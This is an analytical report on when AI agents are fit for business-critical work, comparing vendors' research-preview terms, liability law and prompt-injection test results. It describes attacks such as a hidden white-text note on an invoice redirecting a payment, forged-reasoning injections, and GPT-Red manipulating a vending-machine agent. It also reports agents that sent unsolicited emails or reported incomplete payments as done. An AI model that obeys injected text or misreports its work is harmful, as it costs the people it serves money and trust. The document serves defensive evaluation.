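# Research previews and production readiness: how to judge whether an AI agent is fit for business-critical work

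## Background on AI agents, release stages and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as opening files, browsing, sending messages or running code. AI companies often release agents under the label "research preview", which means that people can use them and give feedback before the company presents them as finished. Businesses want agents for work such as paying suppliers, answering customers and changing records. Some of this work is business-critical, meaning that a failure would cause serious financial, legal, safety or operational harm.

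An agent is production-ready if people can rely on it for a stated kind of real work, under stated limits and supervision. An agent may be ready to summarise meeting notes but far from ready to move money. Readiness is harder to judge for agents than for most software, partly because of prompt injection, an attack in which material an AI system reads for its task contains instructions that the system then follows.

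### What an agent does

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, distinguishes agents, which act, from chatbots, which answer. An agent can act because ordinary software runs the model in a loop. In the loop that *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes, a control program called the harness gives the model its current context, which consists of the user's request and every tool call so far with its result. The model outputs either the next tool call or a signal that the task is complete. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and starts the next round.

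An example with an invented company and figures shows how the loop works. The company, a mid-sized manufacturer, receives about 1,000 supplier invoices a month by email. It connects an agent to the accounts mailbox, the purchase-order system and the bank's payment tool, and asks the agent to process new invoices and prepare the payments. One morning an invoice arrives for €4,800 of packaging.

1. The model outputs a call to the mailbox tool. The harness runs it and returns the email and the attached invoice as text.
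2. The model outputs a search for the order number printed on the invoice. The result is an order for the same goods at the same price.
3. The model outputs a call to the payment tool, containing the supplier's name, the amount and an account number. The tool places a payment in the queue.
4. The model outputs a short report and the signal that the task is complete.

The company still has to decide whether a person looks at the queue before the bank acts on it.

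A chatbot with the same invoice could at most have told a clerk what to pay. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. They also note that definitions of "agent" vary between fields. To qualify for their index of 30 products, a product had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals (in practice, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), change things in the outside world, and handle a range of tasks. An agent built only for invoices would not meet the last requirement, but it would still put the company's money at risk because it can change things in the outside world.

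### Release stages

Software vendors commonly release products in stages, and Google publishes unusually plain definitions of these stages for its Maps Platform. The industry calls the uptime promise in the table a service-level agreement.

| Stage | Google's definition | Where to use it | Support and uptime promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | A prototype for collecting customers' feedback, typically lasting up to 12 months | "generally suitable for use in test environments only" | None |
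| Preview | Ready for customers to test before adopting it, but possibly missing features | Test environments only, unless Google states otherwise | None |
| General availability (GA) | "production ready", though sometimes open only to a limited group | Production | Yes, where applicable |

Google treats the older terms "early access" and "alpha" as similar to Experimental, and "beta" as similar to Preview. Google Cloud used early access, alpha, beta and GA until October 2020, when *And then there were two* (2020) announced that new products would launch only in Preview or GA. Google Cloud says previews last about six months on average, and it too reserves them for test environments unless it states otherwise.

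Google uses "production ready" to describe how finished and supported a product is for customers in general. A production-ready product may still be unfit to handle a particular company's payments.

Other vendors define release stages differently. DigitalOcean's *Product Lifecycle Stages* rates a public preview "Partial" for production readiness and gives it full support. A customer who assumed that "preview" meant the same thing at both companies could therefore be too cautious about DigitalOcean's previews or too trusting of Google's.

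"Research preview" has no standard definition, and Google's list of stages does not include it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it in *Available beta and research preview features* as an earlier stage than beta. Research previews offer a first look at something the company is exploring and are more likely than betas to change significantly before general availability, while betas are "stable enough for regular use". A research preview is therefore roughly equivalent to Google's Experimental stage, although Anthropic's definition has no equivalent of Google's line about test environments. Anthropic warns that performance and reliability may vary in both research previews and betas, and that some features never become permanent. The contract determines what a vendor owes its customers during a preview.

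### How prompt injection works

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which the language model GPT-3 was asked to translate a text into French but instead followed a sentence in the text that told it to ignore the directions. Adding a warning that the text might contain tricks did not help. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data such as a username. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

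Prompt injection is hard to prevent because an application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, then the next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a model therefore has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was.

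Developers do try to add the distinction. They wrap each piece of text in role tags, which mark its source, such as the system's instructions, the user's turn or a tool's output, and they train models to give tool output less authority than the user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well the tags work. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then wrapped an entire conversation in user tags. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's reasoning and only 2% that it was user text. The style of the text had more effect than its tag, which matters for security because attackers control the style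 of the text they inject.

The same experiments show that an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal in a given test, depends on the attacks used as well as the model. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a webpage that hid a command to upload a file of secrets. When the command only imitated a user's request, the attack success rate was 0–2% for every model but one, which reached 26%. When they added forged reasoning that justified the upload, the rate rose to 56–70% on the same task. A buyer can therefore learn little from a low rate without knowing which attacks were tested. The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may well resist this particular forgery, but their rates will also depend on the choice of attack.

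In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the agent, for instance in a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will later read while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first account of the indirect form, demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and other systems, and listed email as a way to deliver it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview.

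Indirect prompt injection is usually the greater worry for a business, because a company has little control over who sends it email, even though it chooses who may give its agent instructions.

### The hostile invoice

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the guidance for an agent that works with a user's files, browser and apps, lists two conditions that must both hold for prompt injection to do harm. The agent must be able to read information from outside the user's trust boundary, which is the set of sources the user considers safe and under control, and it must be able to take actions that could compromise the user. Anthropic writes that attacks become "more difficult" if either condition fails, not that they become impossible. Running the agent's code in an isolated environment does not by itself remove either condition, because the agent still reads and acts through any email accounts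 and apps the user has connected.

The invoice agent meets both conditions because outsiders write the invoices and the agent arranges payments. Suppose an attacker sends a copy of the packaging supplier's invoice, with the right logo, a real order number and the expected €4,800. A note under the total, in white text on a white background, says that the supplier has changed banks, that the finance department has approved the change, and that the payment should go to the account listed below. A clerk who opens the file sees a normal invoice, but the model receives the visible and hidden text in the same stream. The supplier's name, the amount and the order will all still match even if the model's next call to the payment tool contains the attacker's account number. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes much the same attack and adds that employees cannot reliably check invoice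 details at scale.

Criminals were diverting payments meant for suppliers long before AI agents existed. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts losses from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate or take over business email accounts, at $3 billion in 2025. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, reports that fraudsters also break into a real supplier's systems and send invoices from its genuine address, so checking the sender's address offers limited protection. An invoice that gives the wrong account number but contains no instructions to the model involves no prompt injection, yet it could deceive an agent or a clerk. Prompt injection gives the attacker another way to deceive the agent, through text that the clerk may never see.

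*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests automated attack tools against ten open-source agent applications, including a banking assistant that retrieves an invoice and helps the user pay it. The attacker could write one note on the invoice. Four tools made three runs each, and no money reached the attacker in any of the twelve runs, so the attack success rate was zero.

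One run that Zhou and colleagues trace in detail shows how much the definition of success matters. The assistant selected the attacker as the payee, specified a payment method, and then asked the user to confirm, as its developer's instructions required. The test ended there because the script contained no reply. The scoring rule required a completed transaction, so the run counted as a failed attack even though the note had already worked on the model. The confirmation step held up the payment, and the test does not show whether a busy clerk would have approved it. The main tests used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and allowed a single note per run, so the zero success rate is a poor guide to how a current agent would fare against a persistent attacker. The researchers caution that a failed attack does not show that an agent is secure.

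### Errors without an attacker

Agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. Tiffany and colleagues mention a web-browsing agent that met a "not found" message during a search, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Typical errors in invoice work are more mundane. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a test from 10,656 real receipts, tickets and invoices, and found that models with standard additional training often produced line items that did not add up to the total. People also make mistakes on this work, and the human-made answers in the test were 98.7% accurate after several rounds of review.

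An agent that reads an invoice correctly may still fail to make sure that the payment goes through. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 24 office, household and technical tasks, including work with invoices and purchase orders. The best two completed 22 tasks and the worst three none. In the tasks that changed a record, the researchers also made the tool's first reply ambiguous about whether the operation had gone through. When it had, the models completed 67 of 180 attempts, about the same as the 70 of 180 they completed with clear replies. When it had not, they completed 14. In most cases the agent neither successfully checked the record nor successfully tried again. For the manufacturer, that would leave a supplier unpaid while the agent reported that everything was in order. Repeating an operation that had already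 gone through would pay the supplier twice.

The manufacturer can estimate the rate of such errors beforehand by testing the agent on a sample of old invoices, but the sample would give almost no warning of attacks because nearly all the invoices are genuine. If the agent misreads 1% of invoices, the manufacturer has about ten to correct each month. If a hidden note succeeds 1% of the time, the attacker can send it several hundred times, and each success sends money to an account the attacker chose.

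Judging whether an agent is ready requires specifying the task, the agent's limits and the evidence to be used. The task might be filing the manufacturer's invoices or paying them. The limits cover whether the agent may pay any account or only those the company has already checked, and whether a person reviews payments first. The evidence might be the vendor's label, a published benchmark or the manufacturer's own trial.

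## What the research-preview label means in a vendor's terms

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft write separate contract terms for previews. These terms withdraw much of what the companies promise about finished products, so if a preview fails, the customer relying on it bears nearly all the loss. The four companies differ on whether a customer may use a preview for live work.

### The preview clauses

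Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* apply one clause to any service in "pre-release, beta, preview or similar trial form". A research preview therefore comes with the same legal terms as a beta, although Anthropic describes betas as more stable. The company warns that these services "may not be suitable for production use" and provides them "as-is", with no promise about their quality. It accepts no responsibility for a customer's reliance on them and does not have to cover the customer's losses from certain legal claims (an indemnity). It also caps its liability at the lesser of $1,000 and the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

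The warning used to be firmer. In its commercial terms of January 2024, Anthropic described trial services as "not suitable" for production use, and its *Service Specific Terms* (2025), effective from 1 May 2025, kept that wording. A later version changed it to "may not be suitable", which leaves customers to judge whether a preview suits their work. The cap and the refusal of an indemnity did not change between the 2025 version and the current one, so Anthropic owes customers no more than before if they judge wrongly.

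OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover alpha, preview, early-access and beta services. OpenAI offers these services as-is "to allow testing and evaluation" and excludes them from its indemnities. It gives no warranty, or contractual promise, that a preview will run without errors or ever become generally available. It also does not promise that a customer's content "will be secure or not lost or damaged". For an invoice agent, that content would include the bank details it reads. OpenAI sets no separate cap on liability for previews, so any limit must come from the customer's main agreement.

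Google's *Service terms* for its cloud platform give no indemnity for products that have not reached general availability, and they allow Google to change or withdraw such products without notice. Google caps its liability for them at $25,000 or the limit in the customer's main agreement, whichever is lower. It also tells customers not to process personal data with these products unless it has indicated otherwise. Invoices often contain personal data, such as the name and bank account of a self-employed designer, so a company that uses a preview agent to process invoices could go against this instruction even if the agent makes no mistakes.

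Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit customers to evaluation and testing unless Google permits more in writing. Customers may not use the previews for commercial or production purposes or disclose the output to third parties. An invoice agent that emailed a supplier about a missing order number would break the disclosure rule. However, Google lifts these restrictions on its agent platform for a list of preview models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for paid previews. A customer covered by one of these exceptions may use the preview in production, but the as-is terms and the $25,000 cap still apply.

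Microsoft's terms for Azure previews, updated in November 2026, are the strictest of the four. Microsoft groups previews designated "research" or "experimental" with other early-stage products, and customers may only test these internally. Customers may not use them in production or in a "live" operating environment unless the product's documentation makes an exception. For generative AI previews in general, Microsoft uses the milder phrase "not intended to be used in production".

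Microsoft also gives the most direct warnings about security. It cautions that preview models on its Foundry platform may be more susceptible to jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules. In its *Preview Supplemental Terms* for one type of Azure virtual machine, Microsoft adds that previews may have "lesser or different privacy and security measures" than Azure services normally do. Microsoft does not say in either warning how large the difference is.

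| Vendor | Production use of previews | Indemnity | Cap on liability for previews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed, with a warning that it may be unsuitable | None | Lesser of $1,000 and twelve months' fees |
| OpenAI | Offered for testing and evaluation | None | No separate cap |
| Google (generative AI) | Forbidden, with listed exceptions | None | Lesser of $25,000 and the main agreement's limit |
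| Microsoft (Azure) | Forbidden for "research" previews unless documentation makes an exception | No copyright indemnity for "research" previews | No separate cap |

The manufacturer could, at its own risk, connect an Anthropic preview to its live accounts mailbox without breaching Anthropic's preview clause. Connecting a Microsoft "research" preview to the same mailbox would normally breach its contract with Microsoft.

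### What a customer could recover

Suppose a firm pays Anthropic $200,000 a year and loses $500,000 through an agent that is still in preview. The cap is the lesser of $1,000 and $200,000, so the firm could recover at most $1,000, or 0.2% of its loss, even if it proved Anthropic was at fault. A firm that paid $2,000 a year would have the same cap, and one that paid nothing would have a cap of zero. Anthropic's standard terms also send disputes to an arbitrator, in Dublin or San Francisco depending on where the customer is based, and few firms would go to arbitration for $1,000.

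Once the agent reached general availability, the ordinary limits in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* would apply. The cap would rise to the fees the firm paid over the previous twelve months. That is $200,000, or 40% of the loss, so the firm would still bear at least $300,000. If it had become a customer only three months earlier, the cap would be about $50,000, the amount it would have paid by then.

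The firm might well recover less than the cap, because Anthropic also excludes categories of loss, including lost profits, lost revenue and lost data. If $150,000 of the $500,000 went to a fraudster and the other $350,000 was profit lost when unpaid suppliers stopped delivering, the firm could claim at most $150,000.

To recover even that, the firm would have to show that Anthropic had broken some duty to it. The ordinary terms make this difficult. Anthropic provides finished services "as is" too, and disclaims any warranty that their outputs are accurate, complete or error-free. The customer is responsible for evaluating whether the outputs suit the task and deciding where a person should review them, so a firm that let an agent pay invoices without review would have to explain that decision.

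General availability would also bring an indemnity from Anthropic that is exempt from the cap. It covers only third-party claims that the paid service or its outputs infringe intellectual property. That could be valuable to a firm that publishes generated images, but it would not cover a payment sent to a fraudster. For an invoice agent, the higher cap is therefore the main financial difference between a preview and a finished product.

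Under Google's current preview terms, a customer could recover at most $25,000 of the same $500,000 loss. Under an older agreement for companies that test unfinished products, which Google last modified in January 2023, a customer established outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland cannot claim damages and can only end the agreement. A customer established inside that area can claim up to the limit in its main Google Cloud contract. Testers must also indemnify Google against claims that arise from their own use of the product, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

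A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms than these standard ones, since Anthropic allows amendments that both parties sign. Anthropic can also change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively, so a customer should keep a copy of the version in force when it starts using an agent and of every later version.

### What the label leaves open

None of the four companies' preview terms specifies an attack success rate, or any other test result, that an agent must achieve before it enters or leaves a preview. A cautious vendor could keep a well-defended agent in preview for a year while a less cautious one released a weaker agent as finished. The manufacturer therefore cannot tell from the label how an agent would handle the hostile invoice.

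The terms do not set an end date either. Anthropic provides previews "on a temporary basis" without saying for how long, and Google may discontinue one at any time. A company that had moved its accounts staff to other work could be left with 1,000 invoices a month and no agent to process them. The risk is the same however well the agent performs, and the company can reduce it only by keeping another way to do the work.

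Some previews involve ordinary business work on a large scale. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI launched workspace agents, which teams build and share, as a research preview for its business, enterprise and education plans. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that the company's own accounting team built to prepare parts of the month-end close, including journal entries and balance sheet reconciliations, and to produce the documents people need for their review. A manager at Rippling, a software company that tested the agents early, described a sales agent that ran automatically "in the background on every deal".

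A preview may also cost money. OpenAI said at launch that workspace agents would be free until 6 May, when credit-based pricing would begin. It had not announced an end to the preview, so customers had to plan to pay for a product that OpenAI offered without a warranty. But the agents became generally available on 22 May. On the same day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026), the company extended the free period to 6 July, so charging would begin after the preview ended.

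Microsoft likewise reserves the right to charge for previews in Fabric, its data platform. Some of these previews are AI agents covered by its terms for generative AI previews, so a customer can pay for an agent that Microsoft does not intend for production. Charging for an agent therefore does not show that the vendor considers it finished.

The workspace agents left preview after a month. OpenAI then added some controls, including safeguards that an agent's builder can set on its actions in each app. A company that used the same agent on 21 and 22 May would have moved overnight from preview terms to ordinary ones, whether or not the agent had improved at its work.

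### Duties that stay with the customer

Customers keep some duties at every release stage. In the section of its terms on agentic features, OpenAI makes users responsible for the actions an agent takes and the content it shares on their behalf. Users must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and communications. OpenAI does not define "appropriate", so a company has to decide, for example, how many of an agent's payments a person should check.

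The rules on money are more specific. Users are responsible for transactions made on their behalf, must monitor their accounts, and must promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider. If the hidden note in the hostile invoice works and €4,800 goes to the attacker's account, the manufacturer is responsible for the payment under these terms and has to contact its bank. It would probably still owe the real supplier €4,800.

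Anthropic takes the same position in its safety guidance for Claude Cowork, which is no longer a research preview. Users remain responsible for all actions Claude performs on their behalf, including financial transactions and scheduled tasks that run while nobody is watching. The guidance also tells users not to expect to validate every command, but to watch for unexpected patterns instead. Users are therefore responsible for some actions Anthropic does not expect them to check.

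Vendors have a reasonable argument for dividing responsibility this way. The customer decides whether an agent can read a public website or pay suppliers, and the vendor may not know how much money is at stake. A vendor that had to cover every loss would have to either charge all customers for the risks a few take or forbid agents from making payments.

The customer cannot retrain the model or inspect how it separates instructions from data, so the vendor has more control over how often a hidden note succeeds. But the customer can limit the damage a successful note does, for example by restricting which accounts the agent may pay. It has a strong reason to do so because it will bear most of the loss.

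### How far the law limits a disclaimer

A contract cannot release a vendor from every legal duty, and Anthropic acknowledges this by limiting its liability only as far as the law permits. The clearest new restriction is the European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), which requires member states to make manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products. It expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service there after 8 December 2026.

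The preview label does not exempt an agent from the Directive. A product counts as available on the market if a company supplies it for use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the company charges for it. Under Article 15, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person. If a preview agent caused harm that the Directive covers, Anthropic could not rely on its $1,000 cap against the injured person.

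The label could still affect whether a court considers the agent defective. A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how the manufacturer presented and labelled it. A prominent warning might lower what a person is entitled to expect. But courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a vendor that markets a preview to accounting teams can foresee that they will use it for accounting work.

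Other rules would also help a person harmed through prompt injection. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced if a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the damage, although it may be reduced if the injured person was at fault. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, a court must presume the point in question if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

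Manufacturers also have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A vendor would find it difficult to use this defence for prompt injection, which researchers have described publicly since 2022. Under the Directive's wording, the vendor would have to show that the defect could not be discovered, not just that nobody knew how to fix it.

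These protections would be of almost no use to the manufacturer in the example, because the Directive compensates only natural persons and the manufacturer is a company. The damage must also be death or injury, damage to property, or loss of data. Property used exclusively for professional purposes does not count, and neither does data used for professional purposes. A payment to the wrong account fits none of these categories. If a defective agent deleted family photographs and company invoices from an employee's personal laptop, the employee might have a claim for the photographs, but the employer would have no claim for the invoices.

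Products already on the market at the start date stay under the older rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). This complicates matters for software that changes often. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment and creates or increases a hazard. Giving an agent that could only read invoices the power to pay them might qualify, but correcting the layout of its reports would not.

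The Directive leaves national contract and negligence rules in place, so a business would have to rely on those. Irish law governs Anthropic's standard terms for EU customers, and California law governs them for US customers. Whether the $1,000 cap is enforceable depends on the governing law and on the facts, such as whether the vendor concealed a problem it knew about.

Calling a preview "research" does not exempt it from the EU's AI Act either. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development only before a system goes on the market or into service, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A vendor that supplies a preview to businesses for use in their own work has most likely already put it on the market or into service.

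In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The commission is not a party to a vendor's contract, so it can act against misleading advertising even if the contract disclaims what the advertising implied. A visible preview label makes it harder to argue that a vendor misled its customers, but its other advertising also matters. When OpenAI launched workspace agents, it advertised "enterprise-grade monitoring and controls" and built-in safeguards that "help" agents stick to their instructions when they encounter prompt injection. A vendor can make that claim and still decline to promise security in its terms, but an advertisement that promised protection against every attack would be much harder to defend.

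## The case for releasing agents early with warnings

AI companies argue for releasing agents before they are finished because some failures appear only when people use an agent for real work. If the first release is small and carries clear warnings, those failures do limited harm, and the company can fix them before giving more people access. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. On this view, an agent can be ready for a task even if attacks on it sometimes succeed, as long as the losses are small compared with the benefits and the company keeps reducing those losses.

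### Operator's six months as a preview

On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released a research preview of Operator, an agent that filled in forms and ordered groceries through its own web browser. The first users were US subscribers to the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month (Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). OpenAI's announcement, also called *Introducing Operator* (2025), explains that the company was "starting small" to learn from its users. OpenAI planned to extend access to cheaper plans and business customers once it was confident that Operator was safe and usable at scale.

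Operator was far from reliable. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model behind Operator scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of controlling a whole computer, where people scored 72.4%. On WebArena, which imitates online shops, forums and similar sites, the model scored 58.1% and people 78.2%.

OpenAI also published a handful of trials on everyday requests, which support the argument for early release better than the benchmarks do. Operator put a shopping list into a to-do app in all ten attempts, but found a suitable townhouse on a property site in only three out of ten. It found a London concert hall in eight attempts out of ten when the request gave exact hours and mentioned the site's search filters, and in three without those hints. No laboratory can try every website and every wording, but thousands of users will quickly try many of them.

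Agents have improved much since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0 of 72.6% for that model and 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These are not directly comparable with Operator's 38.1%, because they are partial scores and the newer test has different tasks, which take GPT-6 Astra roughly 40 minutes each. OpenAI did not list a WebArena score for the new model.

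The preview came with restrictions as well as warnings. OpenAI trained Operator to decline banking transactions, so in January 2025 it should have refused to make the manufacturer's payments. OpenAI also trained it to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and users had to supervise it closely on email and financial sites. These restrictions are part of the vendors' case, because a company can start with tasks where mistakes do little harm and learn from them before it allows riskier ones.

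On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and read from connected services such as Google Drive. A system card reports a developer's safety tests of a new model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the percentage of attacks in the visual browser that the new agent resisted with the percentages for two versions of Operator, the original and a later one built on the o3 model.

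| Type of attack | Original Operator | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent did better than the original Operator on all three, but worse than the o3 version on both kinds of data theft. It refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, in 89% of test cases, compared with 98% for the o3 version. Six months of real use had not made each version safer than the last, and OpenAI was now giving the agent more tools and a wider audience.

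The figures on data theft describe the model without its surrounding safeguards, and OpenAI added several. It launched the agent with ChatGPT's memory switched off so that an attacker could not extract it, and limited the agent's command-line tool mostly to downloading images and certain datasets. OpenAI said it might revisit these restrictions. This is how iterative deployment should work, provided the vendor loosens restrictions because of what it has learned and not because customers find them annoying.

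### Prompt injection as a kind of fraud

Vendors also argue that waiting for a complete defence against prompt injection would mean waiting forever. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI discusses Atlas, a browser in which an agent can click and type for the user. It compares prompt injection with online scams and writes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, much as banks accept card payments while working to keep fraud at a tolerable level.

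The comparison between prompt injection and scams is partly reasonable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection completely, and businesses already live with invoice fraud. But a scammer usually has to deceive people one at a time, whereas Anthropic warns that a single hidden instruction on a public webpage can compromise any agent that processes it. Many customers of the same vendor could therefore lose money to prompt injection in the same week.

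Vendors try to limit losses with several layers of safeguards. For the hostile invoice, which contains a hidden instruction to pay a new account, they would work roughly as follows.

1. The vendor trains the model on examples of injected instructions, so that it should treat the note as part of the invoice and ignore it.
2. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, scans the invoice before the model acts on it and flags anything that resembles an injected instruction. Anthropic calls its classifiers of this kind probes.
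3. Another classifier examines the model's next action. It might block a payment to an account that the company has never used.
4. Restrictions on websites and network access limit where the agent can go. They would help little here, because the attacker is using the company's own payment tool.

Anthropic combines the second and third layers in a setting called auto mode, and argues that an attack must defeat both independently. If the model followed 4% of hidden notes and the classifiers missed a quarter of those, 1% of all hidden notes would get through. This calculation works only if the layers fail for different reasons, and a note written in the ordinary language of an accounts department might get past all the layers.

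OpenAI also uses AI to search for attacks. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train a model to write injections against Atlas's browser agent. The attacking model could test a draft in a simulator, see how the agent would reason and act, and revise the draft several times. In one attack, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users.

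OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a larger version of the same idea. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods. In scenarios it had not trained on, it succeeded against the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

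OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered attacks that use forged reasoning, similar to those Ye and colleagues tested. GPT-Red's forged-reasoning attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capability, so the model had not become safer simply by refusing more work.

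This work is good evidence that vendors can reduce known weaknesses quickly, but weaker evidence for early release, because OpenAI found these attacks itself. Some of the strategies used against Atlas had not appeared in outside reports or in OpenAI's tests with human attackers. Real use still helps, since OpenAI feeds techniques it observes in actual attacks into the same process, and realistic tests require some knowledge of what people ask agents to do. But early release seems more necessary for studying ordinary mistakes, which depend on the habits of many users, than for studying prompt injection, which a vendor can do intensively before release.

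### Attack success rates that vendors report

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude for Chrome, a browser agent that runs as an extension, as a research preview. Later that year it tested the agent against an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its attacks to the defence it faces, and allowed 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

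The same model looked much weaker in a different test. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. Attackers succeeded at least once in 33.6% of cases when given ten attempts and in 63% when given 100.

Gray Swan's figures also suggest that risk is uneven. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once in about 99% of cases. The actual figure was 63%, which means that some situations resisted nearly every attempt while others were much easier to attack. An average rate can therefore understate the risk to a company whose set-up is one of the easier ones.

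The table gives Anthropic's more recent figures, from its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Each is a share of attempts, measured on models using extended reasoning. The extra safeguards are auto mode in the browser tests and probes in the other tests.

| Model | Type of work | Attempts allowed | Model alone | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5% | 0.08% |
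| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Controlling a computer | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% | 0.18% |

Safeguards outside the model clearly matter a great deal in the browser, but the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't prove that they always work. By a standard statistical rule, that result is consistent with about 2% of similar scenarios being vulnerable. The results for controlling a computer were again uneven. All the successful attacks on the unprotected model came in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 15 of 200 attempts worked, or 7.5%. If the manufacturer's payment system resembled that scenario, the average of 0.54% would be far too low an estimate of the risk.

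Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life in other respects, because the attackers in them can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. A real attacker usually does not know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair point about a stranger who sends one invoice, but it is less reassuring about a criminal who buys the same agent and practises on it privately.

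Newer models are not always more resistant. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, although its safeguards closed the gap in practice. A company would need to retest an agent when the vendor changes the model.

OpenAI reports large gains too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and on 3.77% of indirect attacks. The higher rate is the relevant one for the hostile invoice, which is an indirect attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports 99.79% resistance to indirect attacks, meaning 0.21% succeeded.

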